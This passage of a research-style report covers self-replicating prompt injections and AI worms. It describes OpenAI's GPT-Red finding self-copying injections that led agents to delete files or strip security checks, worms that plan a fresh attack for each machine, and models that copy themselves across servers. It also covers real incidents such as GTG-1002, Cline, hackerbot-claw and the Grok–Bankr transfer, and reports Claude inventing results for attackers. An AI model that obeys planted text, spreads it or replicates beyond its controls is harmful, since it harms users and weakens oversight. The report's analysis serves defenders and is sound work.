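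Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published after 144 days, with no fix in place, but withheld the text of the attack. The 144 days must have begun before Microsoft's confirmation, since Joos's article of 1 August appeared only 123 days after that confirmation.

In this case people carry the text between the AI systems. Someone has to choose the affected document and ask Copilot to work from it, which slows the worm but doesn't necessarily make R small, because a popular template can be used for hundreds of documents over several years. Clean-up is also difficult, because the hidden text would stay in the files even after a successful fix to Copilot. The fix would make the text harmless to Copilot, just as OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone at once, but an assistant from another company might still follow it.

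### OpenAI's finding of September 2026

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. It had found these injections through *automated red-teaming*, in which one AI model searches for attacks on another so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red for this. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June, about three months before the post.

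OpenAI's researchers had given the attacking model an additional goal. The text it planted had to make the target repeat that text where others could read it, as well as carry out a harmful task. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the training environments particularly emphasized tasks involving connected services such as email and calendars. The attacking model found ways to get the text copied because the researchers had asked it to.

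In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. The assistant did both, but it wrote the reply in Spanish, as the email instructed, and included the planted text. The Spanish was harmless and made it easy to see that the assistant had obeyed the email. Other examples were more destructive. One agent, asked to prepare a spreadsheet, deleted a folder of reports and then wrote the attack into a file. Another removed a security check from the script that builds a piece of software.

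In another test, on the workplace messaging service Slack, the agent read a series of messages that each led it further from the user's task. It ended up sending messages for the attacker and reposting the planted text. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) notes that the attack used these gradual steps instead of a direct order to do something forbidden. A filter that examines each message separately would probably be less likely to catch this approach.

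| Route | Vulnerable model | Attacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Internal research version based on GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Files | Internal research version based on GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Slack, several steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software for coding agents |

OpenAI said it had no sign that such injections had been part of a real security incident or appeared outside its training environments. The agents' actions, including the deletions, were simulated. Cross also points out that each published example shows one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. The finding establishes that an agent can obey and copy in the same task, but not that a second agent would obey the copy, which is what R measures.

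The attacker and the target in each test also came from the same family of models. An attack refined against one family may work less well on another company's model, and messages between firms may well pass between models made by different companies. But many firms use the same few models, so a text that works on one agent is likely to reach many similar ones.

### Training against the attack

OpenAI responded by adding self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training. The company expects future models to resist self-copying instructions better because they will have been exposed to them before release. CBINEWS raises the possibility that the training could instead teach models to carry out these attacks unnoticed, but offers no evidence.

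GPT-Red's earlier results give some reason to expect improvement. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model trained against GPT-Red, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. OpenAI had kept the test environments out of training. For *indirect* injections, where the planted text sits in an email, file or web page, the announcement reports that the latest models scored above 97% on several tests involving browsing and developer tools.

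Self-copying text usually arrives indirectly, so the second figure is more relevant. If an agent obeys 3% of planted texts, R exceeds 1 only when each affected agent reaches more than 33 others that can also pass the text on. Most email conversations reach far fewer, but a company-wide mailing list or a widely used code repository may reach enough.

These rates also depend on who is attacking. In a replica of an earlier public contest, human red-teamers found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Both attackers could search for an attack that worked, so neither figure is the share of messages that an agent obeys. But a firm that had tested its agents only against people would have been far too confident in them. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI does not expect to eliminate such attacks completely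 but is optimistic about reducing them.

### Is it only prompt injection again?

When the Morris II researchers sent OpenAI their paper in 2024, a spokesperson replied that they seemed to have exploited a prompt-injection weakness by relying on input that nobody had checked or filtered. The same explanation would fit every later case. On this view, each affected agent in a chain makes the same mistake of acting on unchecked input, and the remedy is to stop agents from doing so.

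That account of the flaw is right, but a connected agent also receives the text from a sender it has reason to trust, which can make the agent more likely to obey.

Models already learn to treat sources differently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the July announcement, describes an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks inputs by authority. The developers' instructions rank above the user's, which rank above anything the agent finds in a document or receives from a tool. An outsider's email belongs at the bottom. Suppose, however, that the haulier in the invented insulin case has set up its agent to accept delivery changes from the wholesaler's agent. The fraudster's text enters the wholesaler's system with no authority, but the haulier's agent receives it as a customer's request, which ranks higher even if its wording is unchanged.

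Checking the sender's identity does not help here, because a message relayed by the wholesaler's agent really does come from the wholesaler, and a digital signature would confirm it. Authentication can expose forgeries. Several of the attacks that OpenAI found were of this kind and posed as something more trustworthy, such as a system warning or a record of the agent's own earlier work.

An intermediary agent may be able to edit files that the attacker cannot. GPT-Red's training assumes an attacker who controls one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and who cannot alter privileged files such as a user's standing instructions to the agent. This is a sensible model of an outsider, but an affected agent inside the firm may have permission to edit those privileged files. Whatever it writes there will carry the user's authority the next time an agent starts work, and training against outsiders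 does not necessarily prepare a model for that.

A calculation with invented rates shows how much the sender could matter. Suppose agents obey 2% of planted texts from strangers but 30% of those from a partner's agent, and that each affected agent writes to five partner agents. A firm that tests only with strangers' emails would estimate R as 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 and conclude that any chain would quickly die out. But after the first agent is affected, the text spreads between partners, so the true R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is high enough for the chain to grow. The 2% rate would be unlikely to prevent a chain from starting, because an attacker can send thousands of emails.

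It is not yet known whether real agents show such a gap. Yang and colleagues' comparison, in which the same text comes once from a stranger and once through a trusted partner, would settle the question. OpenAI's published examples do not include this test, and the Copilot and ZombieAgent findings do not address it. Wu and colleagues' results on half-finished work suggest that context has a large effect, but their experiment varied the task's history, not the trust between agents.

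There is some evidence that agents give too much weight to material from familiar places. Antipov mentions a test of 11 popular coding agents in which instructions planted in a project's own files could make 10 of them run dangerous commands in at least some scenarios. Those files act as an intermediary, because a developer who downloads a project usually wants the agent to follow its documentation. Telling the agent to distrust every such file would remove this weakness, but the agent would then be much less useful, like a haulier's agent that ignores customers.

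### Copying without adaptation

A fixed text can do great damage as it passes through a thousand agents, even if none of them adjusts to the others. In Agent Smith, the image stays the same from the first round to the last, and the spread depends on two constant rates. Morris II, ZombieAgent and the Copilot worm also show copying and its effects. Each agent writes a different email or report, but the planted instruction determines the harmful part in advance.

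Prompt Infection goes a little further by including a simple form of coordination. Its agents divide the work according to their tools, and one uses what another has collected. But the attacker wrote that division of labour into the text beforehand, and an agent that met an unexpected obstacle had no way to change the plan for the others.

GPT-Red's training does show systems adapting to each other. It trains alongside a varied group of models that defend against it. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on a defender, and uses the response to revise the attack before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if that version works, while the defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task. Wallace and colleagues report that the attackers developed new strategies as the defenders improved.

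The paper also measures adaptation within a single task. A model with fixed parameters attacked a defender either in many independent attempts or in the same number of sequential attempts, where it could learn from each result. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of attempts. A copied text resembles the independent attempts, because a failure with one agent does not improve the version that reaches the next.

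OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised against a simulated copy and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red adapted to the agent, but nothing spread from the vending machine to other systems.

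The September finding was the first in this group of studies to combine copying with adaptation, as an attacking model that learns from its failures searched for text that copies itself. But the model did its adapting before the text went out. Once an agent has read and copied the text, the text cannot adapt to a new filter or to a recipient with different tools. For that, the attacking model would have to travel with the text, or an affected agent would have to work out the next attack itself.

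## Worms that plan a new attack for each machine

In 2026 researchers built worms that use an AI model to work out a separate attack for each computer they reach. Such a worm breaks into machines directly, so it doesn't need anyone else's AI agent to obey planted text. The researchers ran all the tests on machines they controlled, so the results are evidence of how the worms spread and adapt, but not of how a real attack would end.

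A traditional worm uses a fixed method of attack. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on one flaw in Windows, and patching that flaw kept it out. A worm with a language model can examine a machine, guess at its weaknesses, try one and change its plan if the attempt fails, so a patch removes only one of its options.

The worm also needs somewhere to run the model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, described an early prototype that used a model already installed on the computer it had reached. Few computers then had such a model or a chip powerful enough to run it, which limited the technique to high-end workstations and some new laptops. The worms of 2026 can bring a model with them or send prompts to one on another captured machine.

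### The Toronto worm

The most thorough test appears in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. The team released a worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The team did not train the model further, but they built software around it that supplied relevant information and handled routine tasks.

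The experiment consisted of 15 runs of seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but they are 70% of its 33 machines. The 73.8% is their share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had correctly identified.

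Of 954 attempts across all the runs, 785 identified the weakness, 346 gained control and 306, or about one in three, produced a working copy. Faulty code, rather than a bad choice of method, caused two-thirds of the failed break-ins, so a model that writes better code would probably succeed more often. The worm still reached most of the network because its copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed.

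Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read public security notices, and it took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Firms often take weeks or months to install a patch, so a worm that can use a flaw within days of its announcement would reach many of them before they installed the patch.

The experiment does not give a useful reproduction number. Dividing the 20.4 new copies by the 21.4 total copies, including the first, gives 0.95, but this is not evidence that the worm spread too slowly to grow. Every copy except the first has exactly one parent, so any outbreak that runs out of machines gives a figure just under 1, however fast it began.

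### Who could switch it off

WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill switch (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*). The Toronto worm has no equivalent. Captured machines with a suitable GPU can run the model, and the others send their questions to one that does. If that machine goes offline, the questions go to another. No AI company supplies the model while the worm is running, so none can cancel an account or refuse a request. The initiator pays nothing for further infections because the victims' machines provide the computing power.

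Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not neutralise the worm, since the surviving copies could reinfect cleaned ones. That holds only while the surviving copies can reach a machine that runs the model. Only 5 of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, so isolating those five would stop the other copies from planning unless they could reach a captured GPU elsewhere. In the experiment they could, because the worm was able to use machines outside the network from the start.

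The researchers also tested this independence only in parts. During the seven-day runs, the worm's model ran on a pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed the model and launched a copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Together, these results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the main runs did not show that one could last a week using only captured computers.

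Network controls outside the machines the worm could infect kept it in the laboratory. Their position mattered because the worm could have tampered with a safeguard on a machine it had infected. On several occasions, it rewrote its own code after a failed attempt.

A worm that ran on commercial AI services would be easier to stop, because the provider could block the accounts it used. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a possible worm of this kind that uses stolen logins.

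### Palisade's replication tests

A worm that carries its model has to install many gigabytes of files and get them working on an unfamiliar computer. Earlier research, including work described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, tested the component skills separately. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy.

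| Model | Released | Runs with a working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so instead of copying themselves they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Opus 4 already gained administrator control in all 36 of its runs, but usually failed to transfer the model or get it working. The later models were much better at this kind of system administration, so the rise is not evidence that Claude became better at breaking in.

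Open-weight models did copy themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, the same 33% as GPT-5.4. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started it once on a computer in Canada, and it copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, finding a different weakness on each. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

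Success was less reliable in repeated tests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. With one attempt per copy, R would be far below 1 and almost every chain would soon end. A copy that could keep trying would need, on average, about five attempts to produce another copy at the first-step rate, or about 16 at the third-step rate. Whether the worm spreads therefore depends on how many suitable targets a copy can find before somebody stops it, which the tests did not measure because they supplied the target's address.

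Refusals would have slowed the chain further, since the model declined at the third step in 327 of 421 runs. But anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to comply, so refusals may not stop a determined initiator.

### Small models on household devices

Servers with powerful GPUs are still a small share of the machines on the internet. In its study of 12 October 2026, Anthropic therefore looked at much weaker devices, which are common and often poorly secured. Anthropic tested two parts of the problem separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

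The researchers tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, did so on eight of nine types. They also ran a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

Anthropic also tested whether a model could spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices with some security removed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, from which it installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic stressed that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices,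 according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

Anthropic projects that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Tom's Hardware says the projection is based on an index of general AI capability. General progress may be a poor guide to replication, because replication requires a long series of steps to all go right.

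### Which objections still hold

Critics of the Palisade study objected that its targets were deliberately vulnerable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried less about AI escaping control than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. Each Palisade target had one easy weakness and stored its login details where few real applications would. The objection applies less to the Toronto study, whose worm faced a varied network with flaws that attackers have used in practice and had no advance knowledge of them. But every machine in that network had at least one weakness and could connect to every other, while a real network would contain many machines that the worm could not reach or break into.

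The size of model files is now a weaker reason to doubt that these worms could spread unnoticed. Palisade's largest model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and transferring that much data to a television box would be conspicuous. In the Toronto design, however, most captured machines never receive the model, because they send queries to a few that have it. Those few would tend to have powerful GPUs, and their owners may be used to large transfers.

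A worm that spreads slowly gives defenders time to respond only if they notice it. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, in which firms took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Defenders would probably find this worm sooner, because its makers chose not to give it any means of hiding.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic estimates Qwen3.5-9B would need 28–51 hours to set itself up on a household device. The article calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years of work in total, even at the faster rate. But copies work simultaneously, so slow copying alone does not rule out a large outbreak. If every copy made another every 28 hours and nobody cleaned up any device, one copy would become two million in 21 doublings, or about 25 days. The real time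 would be longer because targets run out and attempts fail.

None of the three studies weakens the objection that the attacks faced no defenders. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or active monitoring, Palisade's targets had no defensive layers, and Anthropic did not test real-world security controls. The Toronto worm left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. A future attacker could try to hide such traces, but it is unknown how well a model would do that while people were hunting for the worm.

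### The estimated chance of a $10 billion worm

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tried to estimate the financial risk. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events, between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked about worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017.

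Respondents compared a situation in which AI did not improve any further with one in which a study at the end of 2025 found that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with frontier AI for three months, could develop an "elite exploit". An elite exploit attacks widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything, and gives extensive control of the machine. By default, the survey assumed that the AI models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

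Under that assumption, the median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17–21 people answered each wave of the survey, so a few different answers could move the median noticeably. The researchers treat the figures as rough orders of magnitude.

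The tripling also depends on the assumed capability, so someone who thinks there is an even chance of it should double the baseline estimate instead. In the survey, the median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because AI became much better at developing exploits after the survey, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. They did not think their threshold had been met, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available.

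Their estimate concerns a different danger from the Toronto worm. An elite exploit would let someone write a traditional worm that attacks every machine the same way. Such a worm could spread worldwide in hours, but a single patch could stop it. The Toronto worm needed no such exploit, but it took days to spread, using weaknesses that varied from machine to machine. An attacker could combine the two, using fixed code for speed and a model where that code fails. Neither the survey nor the experiments measured that combination.

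### How far the copies work together

Palisade's copies worked in sequence. Each received the original instructions, attacked the next machine and passed them on. An agent could hand the copying to a helper, but no later copy reported back to an earlier one or changed what the others did. In Anthropic's tests, small models could request help from a larger one, but Tom's Hardware reports that they were unable to do so meaningfully.

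The copies of the Toronto worm coordinated in ways the researchers had programmed in advance, so the coordination was not emergent. The copies reserved targets so that two did not attack the same machine, shared computing power and pooled the passwords they found. A password found by one copy could help another get into a machine, because the password for one machine was often stored on a different one.

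Learning across the group was more limited. Each copy revised its plan as it worked on a machine, and the model could read new security notices, but the model's parameters stayed the same across generations. When one copy failed, another often succeeded by starting over with different reasoning, so each new attempt gave the worm another chance of success. The figures do not separate the benefit of these extra attempts from the benefit of shared information. Running the worm again with sharing turned off would separate the two.

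## Intrusions of 2025 and 2026 that ran through other people's AI agents

The worms described so far ran on networks that researchers controlled. Since September 2025, attackers have also used other people's AI agents in real intrusions, where the targets had not consented and defenders could respond. People started these intrusions on purpose, but much of the damage came from stolen *credentials*, such as passwords and access tokens, which work just as well without AI. The table separates the steps in which one AI system acted on another from those that needed only a credential or a human decision.

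| Case | AI acting on AI | Stolen credentials | Human choices | Adaptation to another AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Copies of Claude worked under a coordinating Claude | Claude collected and tested them | Targets, break-ins, data to take | None reported |
| Cline, February 2026 | None established | A token for publishing software | Releasing the altered version; deleting the wrong token | None reported |
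| hackerbot-claw, February–March 2026 | An automated attacker tried to direct two organisations' agents, which refused | Tokens from some targets | Probably targets and methods | Possible, after refusals |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | None reported | Nearly every link | Releasing malicious versions; replacing only some credentials | None reported |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Bankr's bot obeyed Grok's reply | None reported | The message and the payee | None reported |

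### GTG-1002, a campaign under human direction

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran on Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

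The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and built software that split each attack among many copies of the model. Some copies scanned networks, while others tested passwords or sorted stolen data, and each task looked legitimate by itself. As in the Jones experiment with two models, people planned how to divide the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a weakness, while the operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5–20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was about 3–5%, but the attack could not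 proceed without approval, so the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of who was in control.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a cascade, another agent might act on an invented result before anyone had checked it, which could change the outcome.

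All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which names no victims, publishes no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records, and does not explain how it identified the group's sponsor. It infers Claude's autonomy partly from request rates of several operations per second, which no person could sustain. That speed shows that the attack was automated, but not how much Claude decided, because the group's own software also managed the sequence of tasks. Anthropic's summary describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the approvals described later in the same document. Judging by those approvals, GTG-1002 was a large misuse of AI that stayed close to its initiator's intentions, and it is a useful baseline for the later cases.

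Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. The bans stopped the group from using Claude through those accounts. But Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could have continued without Claude.

### Cline: a bug report and an unwanted agent

Cline is an AI coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands. The sorting agent also shared temporary files with the process that published new versions of Cline. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that an attacker could therefore have used text in a report's title to get the credentials for publishing Cline.

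Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. His post, *Clinejection*, warned that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished.

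At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unidentified person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release added only an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent from an unrelated project. Cline published a clean version at 11:23, about eight hours later.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes this as roughly 4,000 developers' systems. The number of downloads can exceed the number of developers' machines, because one machine can download a program repeatedly and automated test systems download programs too. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

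Rizwan found no malicious code and no theft of users' data, and he describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project. But the grith.ai post points out that OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on. Whoever published the release had put an agent on many strangers' machines and could have exploited it, though none of these accounts reports an attempt.

It is also not certain that the sorting agent obeyed the attacker, though the grith.ai post and The Next Web both state as fact that it did. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done by that route but publishes no record of the agent doing it. He does credit Khan with finding signs of compromise in Cline's release process, which makes the route likely. Khan says he did not conduct overt testing on Cline himself, according to the AI Incident Database. Even if the agent did obey, its instructions came from a person. An ordinary script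 later installed OpenClaw, so one AI product was used to deliver another without either directing the other.

### hackerbot-claw and the agents that refused it

On 20 February 2026 somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. The account described itself as an autonomous security researcher running on Claude Opus 4.5, and InfoQ (2026) attributes that claim only to the account. It looked for projects whose automatic checks would run a stranger's code with the project's permissions. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects at Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. His count of successful break-ins varies from four to six, and for some targets the logs show only that a command probably ran.

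*When an AI agent came knocking*, later published by Datadog employees Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives a timeline of the attack to the second. An AI system that reviews proposed changes raised an alarm 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw submitted one. The attacker's command had run 16 seconds before the alarm, although it failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded. The attacker managed to add a harmless change on a separate branch of the project, but restrictions Datadog had set beforehand contained the attack by keeping the change out of the main code, and no secrets leaked. The AI system was much faster than a human reviewer would have been, but still too slow to prevent the attack.

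Less than two hours later, hackerbot-claw tried to direct a different Datadog agent, which used Claude to sort problem reports. The planted text was meant to make the agent relabel every open report, and it referred to some of the agent's own defensive instructions. The agent recognised the manipulation and carried on sorting. Fourteen minutes later, it refused a second, different attempt.

The better-known refusal came on 28 February at the ambient-code project. hackerbot-claw proposed replacing the project's standing instructions for its AI reviewer, which also ran on Claude. The new instructions told the reviewer to alter a file and post a false approval. Eilon Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) reports that the reviewer detected the attack within 82 seconds. It posted a warning and advised against accepting the change. Twelve minutes later hackerbot-claw submitted a subtler version, presented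 as ordinary project policy, and the reviewer refused that too.

Sharma calls this the only defence that held in the campaign, but that overlooks Datadog's restrictions and its agent's refusals. Sharma also notes that the ambient-code reviewer had permission only to read and comment. If the attack had worked on it, it could not have altered the file, but it could probably have posted the false approval. A person or program relying on that approval might have accepted the change.

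Four refusals in a row give only limited reassurance. An agent that obeyed one injection in three would still refuse four in a row about 20% of the time. Hamsen and colleagues cite tests in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% with only 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.2% and 8%. An automated attacker can make many attempts, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

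The changed wording after each refusal is the closest any of these cases comes to an attacking AI adapting to a defending one, though a person may have made the changes. Cohen concludes that hackerbot-claw was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer", and he counts the reworded attack at ambient-code as a sign of human judgement. Somebody had also started 10 of the account's 69 automated runs by hand, in four working sessions at regular times of day. Other steps were too fast for a person, such as a first change submitted 11 seconds after the account copied a project. Most likely, a person set the direction and an AI model carried out most of the work, much as in GTG-1002. The exchange also did not escalate, since the second text at ambient-code was milder than the first.

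### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The campaign did its most serious damage to Trivy, an Aqua Security program that many firms use to scan software for weaknesses. Cohen reports that the attacker used a stolen token to take over the project on 28 February and deleted 97 published versions. The attacker also released a tampered add-on for a code editor, designed to start up to five AI coding tools on a developer's machine and instruct them to collect and send out the developer's passwords and keys. The add-on was conventional malware, but the victims' own agents would have carried out the theft. Cohen found no confirmed victim, so the add-on is evidence of what the attacker intended but not of how the agents would have responded.

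Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how an attacker used the remaining access on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to malicious code. Firms that relied on those labels ran the new code without changing anything. It stole their credentials and then ran the normal scan, so they saw the output they expected. Aqua reports containing the attack in about three hours, but the attacker returned on 22 March.

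Two days later, somebody published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, software that connects other programs to many different AI models. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, which they used for security checks, but they were still investigating when they wrote the update. The malicious versions stole credentials and did not try to direct any AI agent.

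The Trivy malware contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua considers it plausible that the group was responsible but warns that the name could be a false flag. Trend Micro has low confidence about who the group's members are. It reports that on 15 April a ransomware gang began publishing victims' data obtained with credentials that TeamPCP had stolen.

Aqua's investigation connects the February theft to the March releases, so that link is fairly secure. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* gives a more tentative account of how the attacker kept access, suggesting that a still-valid token could have exposed the new credentials while Aqua was replacing the old ones.

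The link to hackerbot-claw is much weaker. Sharma and Cohen blame it for stealing the Trivy token, but ramimac.me and Pluto Security name another account, MegaGame10418. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* says TeamPCP itself stole the token. Boost Security Labs' *MegaGame10418* quotes a Trivy maintainer who concluded from audit logs that MegaGame10418 and hackerbot-claw were probably the same attacker. But Aqua's post-mortem, as quoted by ramimac.me, found that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the other events under investigation. The post-mortem probably deserves more weight than one maintainer's reading of the logs, but neither establishes who controlled the accounts. Two attackers may have found the same weakness about five hours apart.

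The later attacks did not need AI, whoever took the token. The attacker used each set of stolen credentials to tamper with trusted software, which then stole more credentials. Aqua warned that stolen tokens were already spreading malware through npm, the public library from which Cline's users had downloaded the altered release. Cline and Aqua both learned of the weakness and closed it, but made the mistake of leaving a credential valid. An attacker used the remaining access 8 days later at Cline and 18 days later at Aqua.

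### Grok and Bankr: a reply that became an order

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is a trading bot that can send cryptocurrency when asked to in a public post. ThreatCluster's *AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that on 4 May 2026 an attacker used Grok to direct Bankrbot to send cryptocurrency from Grok's wallet. The accounts are second-hand, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* presents most details as reported, not confirmed. The transfer itself is on public record, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* identifies the transaction.

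The attacker reportedly gave a wallet linked to Grok a digital membership pass that expanded what the wallet could do. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a message and relay it to Bankrbot. The translation was a payment instruction. Grok posted it as a public reply, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a command, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The wallet lost three billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth between $174,000 and $200,000 by different estimates.

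This is the only case here in which one company's AI system followed another's output with harmful results. It also fits the concern about trusted senders, since the attacker had no authority over the wallet but Bankrbot apparently accepted the same instruction when it came from Grok. However, the chain was only one step long, neither system adapted, and the payment went where the attacker wanted.

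It is unclear who was responsible for the wallet. StationLM, a weak source, describes it as unofficial and says that xAI had no part in it. A public reply from Grok confirmed the incident, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what happened or who owned the wallet. If the wallet was unofficial, xAI may have had no reason to expect that Grok's replies could move money.

About 80% of the money came back after people identified and contacted the recipient, according to ThreatCluster. CryptoSlate lists controls that could have changed the outcome, including a separate review before a wallet gains new powers and a filter for commands in Grok's replies. Bankr could have added the review itself, but xAI would have had to add the filter.

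## Experiments in which agents answer a bad actor, or each other

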